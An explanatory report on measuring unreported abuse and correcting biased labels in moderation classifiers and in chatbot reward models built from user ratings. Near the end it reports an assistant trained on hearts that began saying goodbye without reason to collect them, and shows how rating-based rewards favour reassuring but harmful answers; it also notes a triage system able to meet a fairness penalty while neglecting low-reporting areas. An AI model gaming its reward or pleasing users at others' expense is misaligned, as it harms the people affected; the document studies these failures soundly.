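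Most chatbot conversations also have a single witness. A company could instead treat a recurring fault, such as a wrong medicine dose given to thousands of people, as the incident and count reports per user who receives it. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for software bugs. The method requires grouping the faulty answers correctly, and it works only if users can tell that something is wrong. When someone asks for help harassing an ex-partner and gets it, the user is satisfied and the person harmed never sees the conversation.

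### Random inspections

Inspections chosen without regard to complaints offer a more direct check on unreported harm. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million complaints to New York City with about a million government inspections. The complaints covered 139 types of problem, but the inspections covered only five, including street surfaces, parks and rats.

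In neighbourhoods that inspectors have rated, the model compares ratings with complaints to learn how the chance of a complaint depends on real conditions and on who lives there. It predicts ratings for other neighbourhoods from nearby areas and related problems. For types of problem that inspectors don't rate, it uses the average reporting behaviour for the five types they do rate. This assumes that people report an unrated problem, such as noise, in much the same way as a rated one, such as rats.

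The inspections had to be independent of the complaints. New York inspects buildings for rats both on a schedule and in response to calls, and its data doesn't record which inspections were scheduled. The researchers kept only inspections from weeks when inspectors had visited many other buildings in the same area, a sign of scheduled block-by-block work. A platform has the same problem if it builds its "random" sample from items that reviewers happened to open.

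The combined model's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with later inspections, compared with 0.10 for a model that used complaints alone. Most of that improvement came from the inspection data. Complaints added little for four of the five types, but they helped a lot for rats when inspections became scarce. At the same level of real damage, residents of richer, denser and whiter neighbourhoods complained more, which matches the findings from duplicate reports.

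The equivalent on a platform is an audit of a random sample of all messages, including those that nobody reported. Suppose each group receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are abusive, and auditors judge a random 5,000 from each group. They would expect to find about 50 abusive messages per group, which gives an estimated total of 720 to 1,280 for each. The 400 valid reports from A would then represent 31–56% of its abuse, and the 200 from B would represent 16–28%. These ranges don't overlap, so the platform could conclude that B's members report less of the abuse they receive. It would first have to include the valid reports it had wrongly dismissed, because otherwise it would count some reported abuse as unreported.

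If auditors work at the same pace as in the audit of dismissed reports, this audit takes 1,500 hours. Measuring rare harms takes much longer. At the rate of self-harm in OpenAI's sample, auditors would have to judge 125,000 items to find 50 cases. The platform can save time by sampling suspicious items more heavily, as long as it knows each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

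A random audit works better than repeat reports for chatbots, because the company holds the conversations and can judge those that nobody complained about. It also works for private messages that the platform can read and is permitted to, though users may object to strangers reading them. The company cannot draw a sample from an end-to-end encrypted service.

A random audit can still miss harm that the auditors don't recognise. If they mark the front-door message harmless because they can't see its history, the platform will underestimate both the number of threats and the number of people who stay silent about them.

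### Harm that comes in clusters

Agostini and colleagues estimated unreported flooding without inspections by using the way floods spread. If residents report flooding in every area around one with no reports, that area probably flooded too. Their model estimates both the chance that each area flooded and the chance that its residents would report a flood.

In a test on Hurricane Ida, the model used the first reports from 177 of New York's 2,221 census areas to predict which areas would report later. It scored 0.680 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.647 for counting how many neighbouring areas had reported. Across three storms, the estimated reporting rate was 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents.

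The test on later reports gives no reason to prefer the model that allows for unequal reporting, since a version that assumed everyone reported at the same rate scored 0.682. The test is weak because people who stay silent in the first hours mostly stay silent afterwards, so the later reports are biased in the same way as the early ones. In simulations where the researchers knew which areas had flooded, allowing for unequal reporting raised the score from 0.520 to 0.642.

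On a platform, abuse often clusters by account rather than by location. If one man sends nearly the same message to 30 women and four report it, the other 26 probably received abuse too. The same reasoning applies to scams and coordinated attacks, but it doesn't help with a message written for one victim.

### Comparing groups without knowing the totals

Sometimes a platform needs to know only whether B suffers more than A. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, developed a method called PURPLE that estimates this ratio without estimating either total. It starts from the formula for the crude classifier, with a separate capture rate c for each group:

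P(recorded as harmful | x, group) = c(group) × p(x)

Like that formula, the method assumes that every recorded case is real and that c is constant within a group. It also assumes that an item with features x is equally likely to be harmful in either group. If the same type of message is recorded as harmful more often for A than for B, the method attributes this to a difference in c between the groups.

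Suppose messages with a violent phrase are abusive 90% of the time and messages with a swear word are abusive 30% of the time. With capture rates of 28.8% for A and 6% for B, the records look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violent-phrase messages recorded as harmful | 25.9% | 5.4% |
| Swear-word messages recorded as harmful | 8.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of messages with a violent phrase | 10% | 30% |
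| Share of messages with a swear word | 90% | 70% |
| All messages recorded as harmful | 10.4% | 2.9% |

In the records, abuse of B appears about a quarter as common as abuse of A. But in both groups, violent phrases are three times as likely as swear words to be recorded as harmful. If a swear word scores 1 and a violent phrase scores 3, A's messages average 1.2 and B's average 1.6, so abuse is a third more common among B's messages. This estimate doesn't require the real probabilities, 90% and 30%, because multiplying both scores by the same constant doesn't change the ratio between the averages.

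Shanmugam and Pierson applied the method to partner violence. They cite an earlier estimate that doctors identify only about a quarter of true cases. They used the hospital records of women admitted through an emergency department, with diagnoses as the features, and estimated that violence was about twice as common among women recorded as "legally unmarried" as among the others. A later version, *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, 2024), used two large sets of emergency-department records. It found higher rates among patients who were not legally married, were not white, lived in poorer areas or had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Nobody knows the true ratios, so the evidence that the method works comes from simulations and agreement with earlier research. The estimates also leave out women who never go to hospital.

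The analyst can check the method's assumptions by fitting a second, more flexible model that lets the relationship between each feature and the label vary by group. If that model predicts the recorded labels better, at least one assumption is false. But passing the check doesn't prove the assumptions true. For example, if reviewers never recognise veiled threats, whoever receives them, both models will learn that veiled threats are harmless, and the group that receives most of them will look safer than it is.

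If the assumption fails because the same injuries are more likely to mean violence in the group that suffers more of it, PURPLE understates the gap but still correctly identifies which group suffers more. On a platform, the assumption could fail in the opposite direction. Members of a group may use a slur among themselves as a joke, so a message containing it may be less likely to be abuse when a member receives it. PURPLE could then overstate how much abuse the group receives.

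Shanmugam and Pierson also tried the method on about 448,000 comments from news sites, grouped by the identity each comment mentioned. They estimated the highest rates of toxic speech in comments about transgender, Black, Muslim or gay people. Among comments that most annotators hadn't called toxic, the ones the model scored highest had more annotators who did call them toxic, so the scores are a reasonable way to choose comments to recheck. But the labels came from paid annotators, so this doesn't test the method on user reports.

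A platform can use PURPLE only if it has the text of both reported and unreported messages, so encrypted services can't use it. The method works best for groups who write in the same language, since a Slovak insult and a Polish one share few features. A chatbot company could compare conversations about different groups in the same way, if it trusts its upheld reports. If an audit has found the total for A, the ratio gives an estimate for B.

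### Asking the people affected

A survey can reach people who never filed a report. Suppose groups A and B each have 50,000 members, and 2% of a random sample from each say they received an abusive message last week. That implies about 1,000 victims per group. If the platform has reports from 400 of A's members and 200 of B's, the reporting rates are about 40% and 20%.

Researchers who study partner violence rely on surveys for the same reason. *Measurement innovation for sensitive behaviours* explains that police, medical and support-service records undercount this violence because many survivors never seek formal help. *Can men's violence reporting behavior be improved?* describes women's accounts as more reliable than police or hospital records, but warns that some women hide the violence because they fear being abandoned or losing their children.

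That concealment can be large. *Using machine learning to estimate the incidence rate of intimate partner violence* cites an estimate that women in the US under-report partner violence in surveys by roughly half. If half of B's victims hid the abuse from the survey and all of A's disclosed it, only 1% of B would appear in the survey as victims. B's reporting rate would then seem to be 200 out of 500, or 40%, the same as A's.

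A list experiment gives people more privacy. Researchers give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "My partner has hit me." Respondents say only how many statements are true for them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20% of people have been hit by their partner, and nobody has had to say so directly. *Nothing but the truth* examines the technique in Burkina Faso, where only 0.78% of 10,009 women had disclosed severe physical violence in an earlier face-to-face survey.

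The privacy of a list experiment makes its estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each half and a typical spread in their answers, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about 2 points. A list experiment is therefore a poor way to measure a harm that affects 2% of users.

Surveys and report logs also count different things. A person who received 30 threats and reported one appears in a survey as someone who reported, but the platform's log contains only one of the 30 threats. And the 71% of British children who had experienced harm may include some who saw upsetting content that the platform allows. Ofcom's *Wave 2 survey Technical Report* describes the survey as a study of recalled experiences of harmful content, and a child's recollection can't establish whether a post broke a platform's rules.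 Asking about specific events in the past week, and whether the person reported each one, would make the survey easier to compare with the log.

A survey may be the only practical way to estimate unreported harm in encrypted messages. But it will miss people who left the platform because of abuse, unless the company also contacts former users. It will also miss abuse that children don't recognise, because they can't describe it in a survey any more than in a report.

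Similarly, a chatbot user who follows bad medical advice may not know it was bad until weeks later, so a question at the end of the conversation comes too early. A follow-up survey could catch some of these cases. It wouldn't reach a woman whose former partner used the chatbot to write threats to her, because she isn't the user and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

### Correcting the counts before setting rewards

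In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) build one of these corrections into an AI system's training. The system sorts complaints to New York's Department of Buildings about hazards such as faulty boilers and unsafe scaffolding, deciding, for example, whether to escalate or defer each one. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from numerical rewards, and part of the reward is a penalty for treating rich and poor areas unequally.

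The penalty depends on how equality is measured. Suppose the software correctly escalates 100 of 400 complaints from a rich area and 50 of 200 from a poor one. Both rates are 25%, so the penalty is zero. But if each area had 1,000 incidents, the software dealt with 10% of them in the rich area and only 5% in the poor one. Because the software can avoid the penalty while neglecting an area whose residents rarely complain, Aldridge and colleagues propose estimating the number of incidents first and using that estimate in the reward.

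The order of the steps is right, but the formula given for the first step appears to be backwards. It sets the reporting rate at one minus the share of complaints that are duplicates, then divides the number of complaints by that rate. If an area has 100 complaints about 50 incidents, half the complaints are duplicates, so the formula gives a reporting rate of 50% and an estimate of 200 incidents. If the 100 complaints are about 100 separate incidents, it gives a reporting rate of 100% and an estimate of 100 incidents, with none unreported.

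In Liu and colleagues' model, frequent duplicates are a sign that residents report readily. An average of two complaints per reported incident implies that residents report about 80% of incidents, so the first area would have about 63 incidents, not 200. Many incidents may have gone unreported in the second area, which has no duplicates. A team that copied the published formula would shift attention towards areas where residents already complain the most.

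It is also unclear whether the study's results include the correction. Aldridge and colleagues build it into the reward but later call it the highest-priority extension of their work. They report near-equal treatment across income groups for a 4–7% loss in throughput, but if the software trained on raw complaint counts, treatment is near-equal per complaint, not per incident. They also propose escalating a random sample of low-priority complaints from time to time, a safeguard that doesn't require estimating how many incidents go unreported.

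### Choosing a method

The methods fail for different reasons, so using two is worthwhile if the budget allows. If a random audit finds equal abuse of groups A and B but a survey finds twice as much against B, the auditors may be missing abuse that only its targets recognise.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts with many unconnected viewers | Repeat reports per view | The platform kept only merged reports, or most viewers approve of the post |
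| One scammer or harasser who contacts many accounts | Inference from connected accounts | Some of the silent accounts received something harmless |
| Private messages that the platform can read | Random audit, with a survey as a check | The text doesn't reveal the threat |
| Encrypted private messages | Survey of current and former users | Victims conceal the abuse from the survey as well |
| Two groups with similar language and reliable upheld reports | PURPLE | The same words mean different things in the two groups |
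| Chatbot answers that are visibly dangerous | Random audit of conversations | Rare harms need very large samples |
| Chatbot advice that proves harmful later | Follow-up survey | The user never connects the harm with the advice |
| Abuse that a child doesn't recognise | Audit by child-protection specialists | The abuse takes place where the platform can't see it |

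## Correcting the labels and the training of the classifier

A platform that has estimated how many valid reports it dismisses and how much abuse goes unreported still has a training set full of false labels. It can stop adding new ones almost immediately, but correcting the old ones takes longer because someone has to review each item again. Most items will never get that review. Engineers can instead change how the classifier learns from them, or choose a system that depends less on past decisions. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from mathematics, public datasets and crime records, with very little from live moderation.

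### Three labels instead of two

Engineers should stop storing dismissed reports as examples of harmless content, which requires a third category. An item is "harmful" if a reviewer upheld a report about it and no appeal reversed the decision. It is "confirmed harmless" if people who could see the context judged it and found no violation. Everything else is "unlabelled".

| What happened | Label | What to store with it |
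|---|---|---|
| A reviewer upheld the report | Harmful | The rule broken and the result of any appeal |
| An audit panel with the context found no violation | Confirmed harmless | Each person's judgment and the item's chance of selection |
| A reviewer dismissed the report | Unlabelled | The rule the reviewer applied and the context available |
| Software closed the report | Unlabelled | The cause, such as a low score or a duplicate |
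| Nobody reported the item | Unlabelled | The number of people who saw it |

Under this scheme, the Polish post about curtains would have entered the data as unlabelled, with a note that nobody had reviewed it under the hate-speech rule.

The reasons for closure matter because they show at which step the platform lost a report. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes a medical case in which the chance that a patient's disease appears in the records is the chance that a doctor tests for it times the chance that the doctor stores the result. In *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024) cite an older account of Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. Both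 groups would look safer in police records than they were. Wu and Frias-Martinez had to merge the two steps into a single reporting rate because police forces almost never release the data needed to separate them. A platform can separate them if it keeps its own data on both steps.

The drawback is a shortage of harmless examples. If an audit samples 683 dismissed reports and finds that 10% were valid, it yields about 615 confirmed hard negatives, whereas the old method would have used every dismissed report as a negative. A team can add harmless items from a random audit of all messages, but most of those will be easy to classify.

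### Relabelling with experts, crowds and language models

Expert panels give the most trustworthy labels, but they are slow. If three people each spent three minutes on every report, rejudging 100,000 closed reports would take 15,000 hours of work. *CoPE* describes the same constraint inside platforms, where specialist teams can weigh unusual cases but handle only a tiny fraction of decisions, while frontline reviewers must follow detailed rules with almost no discretion.

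A crowd is cheaper, but its members may disagree about what should happen to a post. *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot on political hate speech in India for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The researchers asked 17 people to choose whether to remove, demote, leave alone or promote tweets from the 2019 election. There were 333 tweets, and each received at least 11 judgments. The annotators agreed unanimously on 39 tweets, and most of them found another 15 impossible to classify. On 109 tweets, at least one person chose removal and at least one chose promotion.

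Chakraborti and colleagues propose training the classifier on the full distribution of answers instead of the majority's choice, so that it predicts how divided people would be about a post. They suggest that platforms could then moderate divisive posts more leniently to preserve political debate.

That rule could fail the people targeted by a coded attack. Only two of the 17 annotators were Muslim. Suppose a tweet attacks Muslims in coded language and, as in the earlier panel example, 80% of the group attacked and 30% of everyone else recognize the attack. About 36% of the panel would then call the tweet harmful. A majority vote would label it harmless, and the lenient rule would treat it as a matter of opinion. Storing the judgments by group would at least show that the people under attack mostly agreed with each other. The pilot was built to test the method, and with so few annotators,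 nearly all graduates or students, it can't show what Indians in general would decide.

Language models are the cheapest labellers. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compares six of them on election posts from X, checks a subset of their labels against those of human annotators, and takes the majority vote of the best three models as the label. The vote corrects a mistake that only one of the three models makes, but not one that two or more of them share.

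*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found a shared mistake. The study used 1.25 million news-site comments that several human raters had judged for toxicity, and treated the majority judgment as correct. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The language models scored 0.10 to 0.33, depending on the model and settings, while a single human rater scored 0.43 against the majority of the others.

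All seven models that Yue and Vance tested tended to label direct address as toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

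In a relabelling project, this could create a false pattern of wrongful dismissal. Suppose 1,000 dismissed reports are about harmless public posts that never say "you", and another 1,000 are about harmless direct messages that say it at least four times. At Haiku's rates, the model would incorrectly label 120 dismissals in the first set and 510 in the second as wrongful. The front-door message does not contain "you".

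The usual checks and corrections neither revealed nor fixed the problem. Replies deep in a thread say "you" more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the raters' labels showed a fall of 0.12 points. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the distortion worse. So did giving it eight labelled examples, although this raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27. The standard correction for a labeller's overall error rates more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points, because it assumes errors are equally common everywhere. A platform should therefore compare a model's labels with human ones separately for each affected group, language and type of message.

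The bias was smaller when Yue and Vance asked about a specific kind of harm. With questions about abuse, hate speech or personal attacks on other forums, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 3 to 8 points more often than other harmless comments, against 17 points in the main test. The human labels have limits too. The original raters, who saw each comment alone, called 7.2% of one set of replies toxic, while other raters, who also saw the comment being answered, called 1.2% toxic. The change of raters may explain part of that gap, but it is still a reason to relabel comments in context.

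The sensible approach is to have the model choose which reports people review and have people supply the labels. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 dismissed reports were valid. On a sample of the news comments, Haiku flagged 65% of the toxic ones and 19% of the rest. At those rates it would flag 650 valid reports and about 1,700 invalid ones, so fewer than three in ten of its "harmful" labels would be right. If a panel instead judged a random 500 of the flagged reports and a random 500 of the others, it would find about 138 valid reports in the first sample and 23 in the second. Scaling each count up to the size of its group gives an estimate of about 1,000 valid reports, whatever mistakes the model made.

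Yue and Vance built a more efficient version, which uses the model's scores to choose the most informative comments for human raters and uses the raters' labels to correct the model's predictions. In simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise. But a sample like this corrects only the labels that people have checked. The platform in the example would know that it had dismissed about 1,000 valid reports, but could identify only about 160 of them.

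### Learning from harmful and unlabelled items

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on a set of known positives, here the upheld reports, and a larger set of items that could be either harmful or harmless. Since a constant capture rate c shrinks every score by the same factor, Elkan and Noto correct an ordinary classifier with one division:

chance of being harmful = score ÷ c

They estimated c as the classifier's average score on recorded positives held out of training. In their illustration, a fifth of 500 positive points had labels, and just 20 held-out labeled points gave an estimate of 0.193 against a true value of 0.2. The estimate assumes that items like the recorded ones are certain to be positive. If all recorded abuse were of the type that is abusive 90% of the time, the average score for group A would be 0.26 instead of 0.288, and dividing the scores by 0.26 would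 turn a 90% chance of abuse into a certainty.

The larger difficulty is that A and B have different capture rates. Dividing every score by the average rate of 0.174 gives the 90% type a score of 1.49 for A, which is impossible for a probability, and 0.31 for B. It also leaves the ranking unchanged. Dividing A's scores by 0.288 and B's by 0.06 gives 0.9 for both, but the platform then has to know which group each new message targets to correct its score.

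Bekker and colleagues move the correction into the training, and allow each recorded positive to have its own capture rate e. If e is 0.06, one recorded case stands for 1/0.06, or 16.7, harmful messages, and the other 15.7 are somewhere in the unlabelled pile. The method first treats every unlabelled item as harmless, then counts each recorded case

- 1/e times as a harmful example, and
- 1 − 1/e times as a harmless example.

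The second number is negative, so it subtracts harmless examples. B's 60 recorded messages count as 60 × 16.7 = 1,000 harmful examples and 60 × (−15.7) = −940 harmless ones, which cancels the 940 abusive messages that the crude design labelled harmless. A's 288 recorded messages also count as 1,000 harmful examples, and they cancel 712 mislabelled ones. On average, training then has the same effect as if every label were correct, although nobody knows which 940 messages to B were abusive. The platform needs the groups only to set the weights, so the finished classifier can score a message without information about whom it targets.

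The correction depends heavily on an accurate estimate of e. If the team takes B's rate to be 0.12 instead of 0.06, the 60 messages stand for only 500, and the 90% type scores 0.45. If it takes the rate to be 0.03, they stand for 2,000, and the classifier will call far too many messages to B harmful. Bekker and colleagues' formula for the bias contains the factor 1 − e/ê, where ê is the estimate. This factor is 0.5 when the estimate is double the true rate and −1 when it is half, so underestimating the rate causes more bias than overestimating it by the same factor.

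Small errors also compound when a team calculates e from the reporting, review and uphold rates. If each of B's three rates is a fifth too high, e is 0.104 and the 60 messages represent 579.

A single capture rate for the whole group can also be wrong. Suppose group B received 500 insults, of which the platform captured 50, and 500 veiled threats, of which it captured 10. Weighting all 60 captured examples by 16.7 (1,000/60) gives estimates of 833 insults and 167 threats. Using separate capture rates of 0.10 and 0.02 gives the correct 500 of each. If the platform captured no threats, weighting can't help because there are no examples to multiply.

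### What the weights cost

Even with the right rates, the corrected data for B are less reliable than the data for A, because each label carries more weight. If the platform captures B's 1,000 abusive messages at random, it will usually capture between 45 and 75 of them, giving a weighted total between about 755 and 1,245. For A, the range is about 903 to 1,097. B would need roughly six times as much data to match A's precision.

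The weights also count each mistake among the recorded cases 16.7 times. In the earlier variation of the example, the platform wrongly recorded 99 harmless messages to B as harmful, alongside the 60 real cases. After weighting, those 99 messages would count as 1,650 abusive messages, more than the 1,000 that were actually abusive.

Negative weights also create a technical problem. With cross-entropy, the loss on each of B's recorded messages falls without limit as the model's score approaches 1, so a large model can reduce its loss by memorising those 60 messages instead of learning what they have in common. Engineers can cap the weights or stop training early. A cap of 10 would give steadier results, but it would treat B's capture rate as 10%, so the 60 messages would stand for 600, which is too low.

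### When some upheld reports were invalid

The method of Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, also allows for harmless items recorded as harmful. For each group, let s be the share of harmful items recorded as harmful, which is the capture rate, and f the share of harmless items recorded as harmful. Every item then counts in both classes:

| Recorded label | Counts as harmful | Counts as harmless |
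|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1 − f) / (s − f) | −(1 − s) / (s − f) |
| Harmless or unlabelled | −f / (s − f) | s / (s − f) |

If f is zero, these weights reduce to those of Bekker and colleagues. For B, with s at 0.06 and f at 0.001, the 159 recorded cases count as 2,692 harmful messages. The other 99,841 messages each count as about −0.017 of a harmful message, or −1,692 altogether, which brings the total to the correct 1,000.

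The result is very sensitive to f when harm is rare. The total would be 1,832 if the team believed that f was 0.0005, and 2,650 if it ignored f. A panel that rechecks upheld reports can correct the total with far less work than estimating f would take, because it can directly remove the 99 of the 159 reports that it finds were harmless.

Wang and colleagues also warn against the popular shortcut of leaving the labels alone and forcing the classifier to catch the same share of recorded harm in each group. A perfect detector would catch 100% of A's recorded harm but only 38% of B's 159 records, because the other 62% were never harmful. Engineers could close that gap only by catching less of A's abuse or by flagging harmless messages to B. In one simplified case, where two groups are identical but one has random label errors in both directions, Wang and colleagues prove that this shortcut produces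 a classifier that flags harmless items as often as harmful ones.

One test used a public dataset of census records with 30% of the women's labels flipped. Forcing equal detection rates for women and men raised the share of negatives wrongly flagged from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points for women and 7 for men, whose labels had been correct.

A team should be more cautious with the paper's formula for converting a detection rate on recorded labels into a true one. The formula assumes that the classifier's output depends on the true label only through the recorded one, as it does if the classifier has merely memorised its training data. If B's records contain only its 60 real cases, a perfect detector catches all 60, but the formula gives a true detection rate of about 7%. The rate on those 60 needs no conversion, because they are a random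 sample of the 1,000.

### Learning the capture rate along with the classifier

A platform that can't estimate its capture rates from audits and surveys can try to learn them during training. Bekker and colleagues start with a classifier that treats unlabelled items as harmless. They use its scores to estimate which unlabelled items are harmful, refit both the classifier and a model of the capture rate, and repeat until the estimates settle.

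This method works only if the capture rate, the share of harmful messages that the platform records as harmful, depends on fewer features than the harm itself. If the platform has recorded 5% of the messages containing some phrase as harmful, its records can't show whether 5% are harmful and it caught them all, or all are harmful and it caught 5%. The method can distinguish these explanations if capture depends only on, say, the target group and whether the message was private, while harm also depends on the words. Veiled threats don't meet this condition, because reviewers dismiss them for their vague wording, so capture depends on the words too.

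Later methods change the procedure or the assumption. In *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023) fit the classifier and the capture rate together under a single objective. On 20 datasets, their method matched or beat the leading methods that estimate capture rates. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* avoids estimating capture rates and makes a different assumption about which positives get labels.

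All of these methods still need outside information. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) illustrates this with counts that may be too low or too high. A record of 200 incidents could mean that 400 occurred and half went unrecorded, or that 160 occurred and 40 of the records are false. Moderation data contain both kinds of error. The paper proposes linking places that are near each other or alike, because their reporting biases are probably similar.

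Wu and Frias-Martinez tested a correction of this kind on 2020 crime data from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago. One branch of their neural network predicts the true number of crimes in an area from past crimes and people's movements, and the other predicts the reporting rate from census figures such as poverty and unemployment. In training, the network multiplies the two predictions and compares the product with the number of reported crimes. To forecast the next day's hot spots, it uses only the first branch.

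They compared it with a similar network that ignored under-reporting, across four cities, three minority groups and four measures of fairness. The corrected network was fairer in 69% of these comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime. The fairness measures mostly concern over-prediction in areas where minorities live. On the measure closest to missed harm, which counts the people in areas wrongly predicted to have no crime, the corrected network was fairer in 50% of comparisons for property crime and 75% for violent crime.

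The corrected network also scored lower on accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of city and crime type. For property crime in Minneapolis, its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of cases found, fell from 0.543 to 0.444. But the test counts only reported crimes, so a correct forecast of an unreported crime counts as an error. Some of the drop may therefore come from correct forecasts of unreported crimes, but these data can't show how much.

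Another weakness of the design is that the network uses poverty directly only to model reporting, though poverty can also affect how much crime occurs. A moderation team that copied the design could make the same mistake with language or age. Balachandar and colleagues could check their New York model against inspections, and they suggest the same approach for other problems with a little reliable data and a lot of biased data. On a platform, the reliable data would be an audit sample.

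### Reading the policy instead of past decisions

Some newer systems avoid learning the platform's old decisions. CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters from the company Zentropi, takes a written policy and a piece of content and judges whether the content breaks the policy. Its developers wanted it to follow any policy it receives, whereas a conventional classifier learns one fixed idea of harm from its labels. They therefore trained it on what they call contradictory examples, to make it interpret the rules instead of memorising them. They report that it equals or beats much larger models from 2025 in seven areas of harm, including harassment and violent threats. It answers in under a fifth of a second, and anyone can download it.

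A false "harmless" label in the platform's records has no direct effect on such a model. If the model keeps missing a kind of abuse, the policy team can add a sentence to the rules, and the change applies to the next message without retraining.

CoPE does inherit errors in the policy. Under Meta's internal guidelines, an attack on a flag counted as an attack on an idea, so a model that followed them could have dismissed the reports about the Polish post, as the reviewers did. Human reviewers sometimes apply a bad rule inconsistently and uphold a few valid reports, but a model may apply it every time. The developers also cite research showing that slightly rewording a policy can change a language model's answer. If engineers choose the wording by testing it on old decisions, the dismissed reports still influence the system.

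CaseLaw, the system described in *Case as Judge*, comes from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote. One model reduces a new post to a short summary and the six to eight passages most relevant to a possible violation. The system then finds the 16 most similar past cases in an editable library of 40,000. Each case votes on the label only if the new post meets that case's own similarity threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no case is close enough.

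That last step is an advantage over a classifier, which scores every message even if it has never seen anything similar. Unfamiliar kinds of abuse can reach a reviewer instead of passing as harmless by default. Corrections also improve decisions on similar posts immediately. Suppose six cases vote on a post, four for "safe" and two for "harmful". If moderators find that two of the "safe" cases were wrongly dismissed and correct them, the verdict becomes four to two for "harmful".

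The developers tested CaseLaw on posts about hostility between men and women, from a set of 50,000 in which a policy change altered the labels of 10,000. In the best categories, its precision reached 86.8% and it found 90.1% of the relevant posts, ahead of the prompted and fine-tuned models in the comparison. The test measured how well the system follows a new policy when the labels are right, but not how it performs when some are wrong.

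Wrong labels can also enter through the posts used to set each case's threshold, where they are less visible than in the library. The developers set the threshold by checking how many violations the case helps to catch among these labelled posts, and how many safe posts it wrongly flags. If the posts include abuse of group B recorded as safe, a correctly labelled case of such abuse will seem to cause false alarms. The developers would then raise its threshold, and it would vote less often. Even if moderators corrected every label in the library, the classifier could still miss the abuse unless they also recalculated the thresholds on audited posts.

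## User ratings and complaints in the training of reward models

When a developer rewards a chatbot based on users' reactions, missing complaints can lead it to write harmful answers more often. The evidence here is better than for classifiers because two large companies have described what happened when they used ratings in live products.

### From a click to a reward

To train a reward model, the developer first turns each reaction into a label. A thumbs up usually becomes a 1 and a thumbs down a 0. Developers can also use behaviour that the user never meant as a rating, such as copying an answer or carrying on with the chat. For example, Meta has counted a new message within ten minutes as a good sign, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

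Silence is the most common user response to an answer and the hardest to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta handled it for its Meta AI assistant. Users could put a heart on any answer, and did so for about 0.1% of them. The team labelled those answers 1 and all the others 0, then raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10% so that the reward model had enough of them to learn from. An answer that got a thumbs down therefore received the same label as one that a satisfied user didn't react to.

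Even when a thumbs down counts, satisfied users can outvote the people an answer harms. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether they can stop taking a medicine. It gives 10,000 of them a reassuring answer, which pleases 9,800 and harms 200 for whom stopping suddenly is dangerous. It tells another 10,000 to check with a doctor first, which annoys 3,000 and harms nobody. In every group, 3% of people click thumbs up or thumbs down, and every click has equal weight.

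| | Reassuring answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users pleased | 9,800 | 7,000 |
| Users annoyed | 0 | 3,000 |
| Users harmed | 200 | 0 |
| Thumbs up | 294 | 210 |
| Thumbs down | 6 | 90 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 98% | 70% |

A reward model trained on these clicks will prefer the reassuring answer. If all 200 people who came to harm had complained and everyone else had behaved as before, the reassuring answer would have scored 60%, below the cautious answer's 70%. Collecting more ratings from everybody wouldn't help, because most people liked the reassuring answer. If all 20,000 people rated, it would still score 98% and the cautious answer 70%. For the cautious answer to score higher on the original clicks, each of the six complaints would have to count for more than 21 ordinary ratings, and nothing in the clicks justifies that weight. There may also be fewer than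 six complaints, since some people won't connect the harm with the answer.

Meta's team had a similar problem with refusals. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a valid one, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped. The team relied instead on a separate safety reward trained on expert annotators' judgments.

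The team then ran a live A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version that gave them no weight, although only about one in 800 of its answers got one. In offline tests it scored lower for helpfulness and safety. It also started to say goodbye for no reason. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, and the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

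### Who rates chatbots

Ratings are rare in other products too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of an assistant for software developers for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and those ratings came from 2% of the conversations.

Users choose whether and when to rate an answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate an answer that was notably helpful or notably bad. If so, ratings would be better for finding obvious failures than for finding mistakes that look like ordinary good answers.

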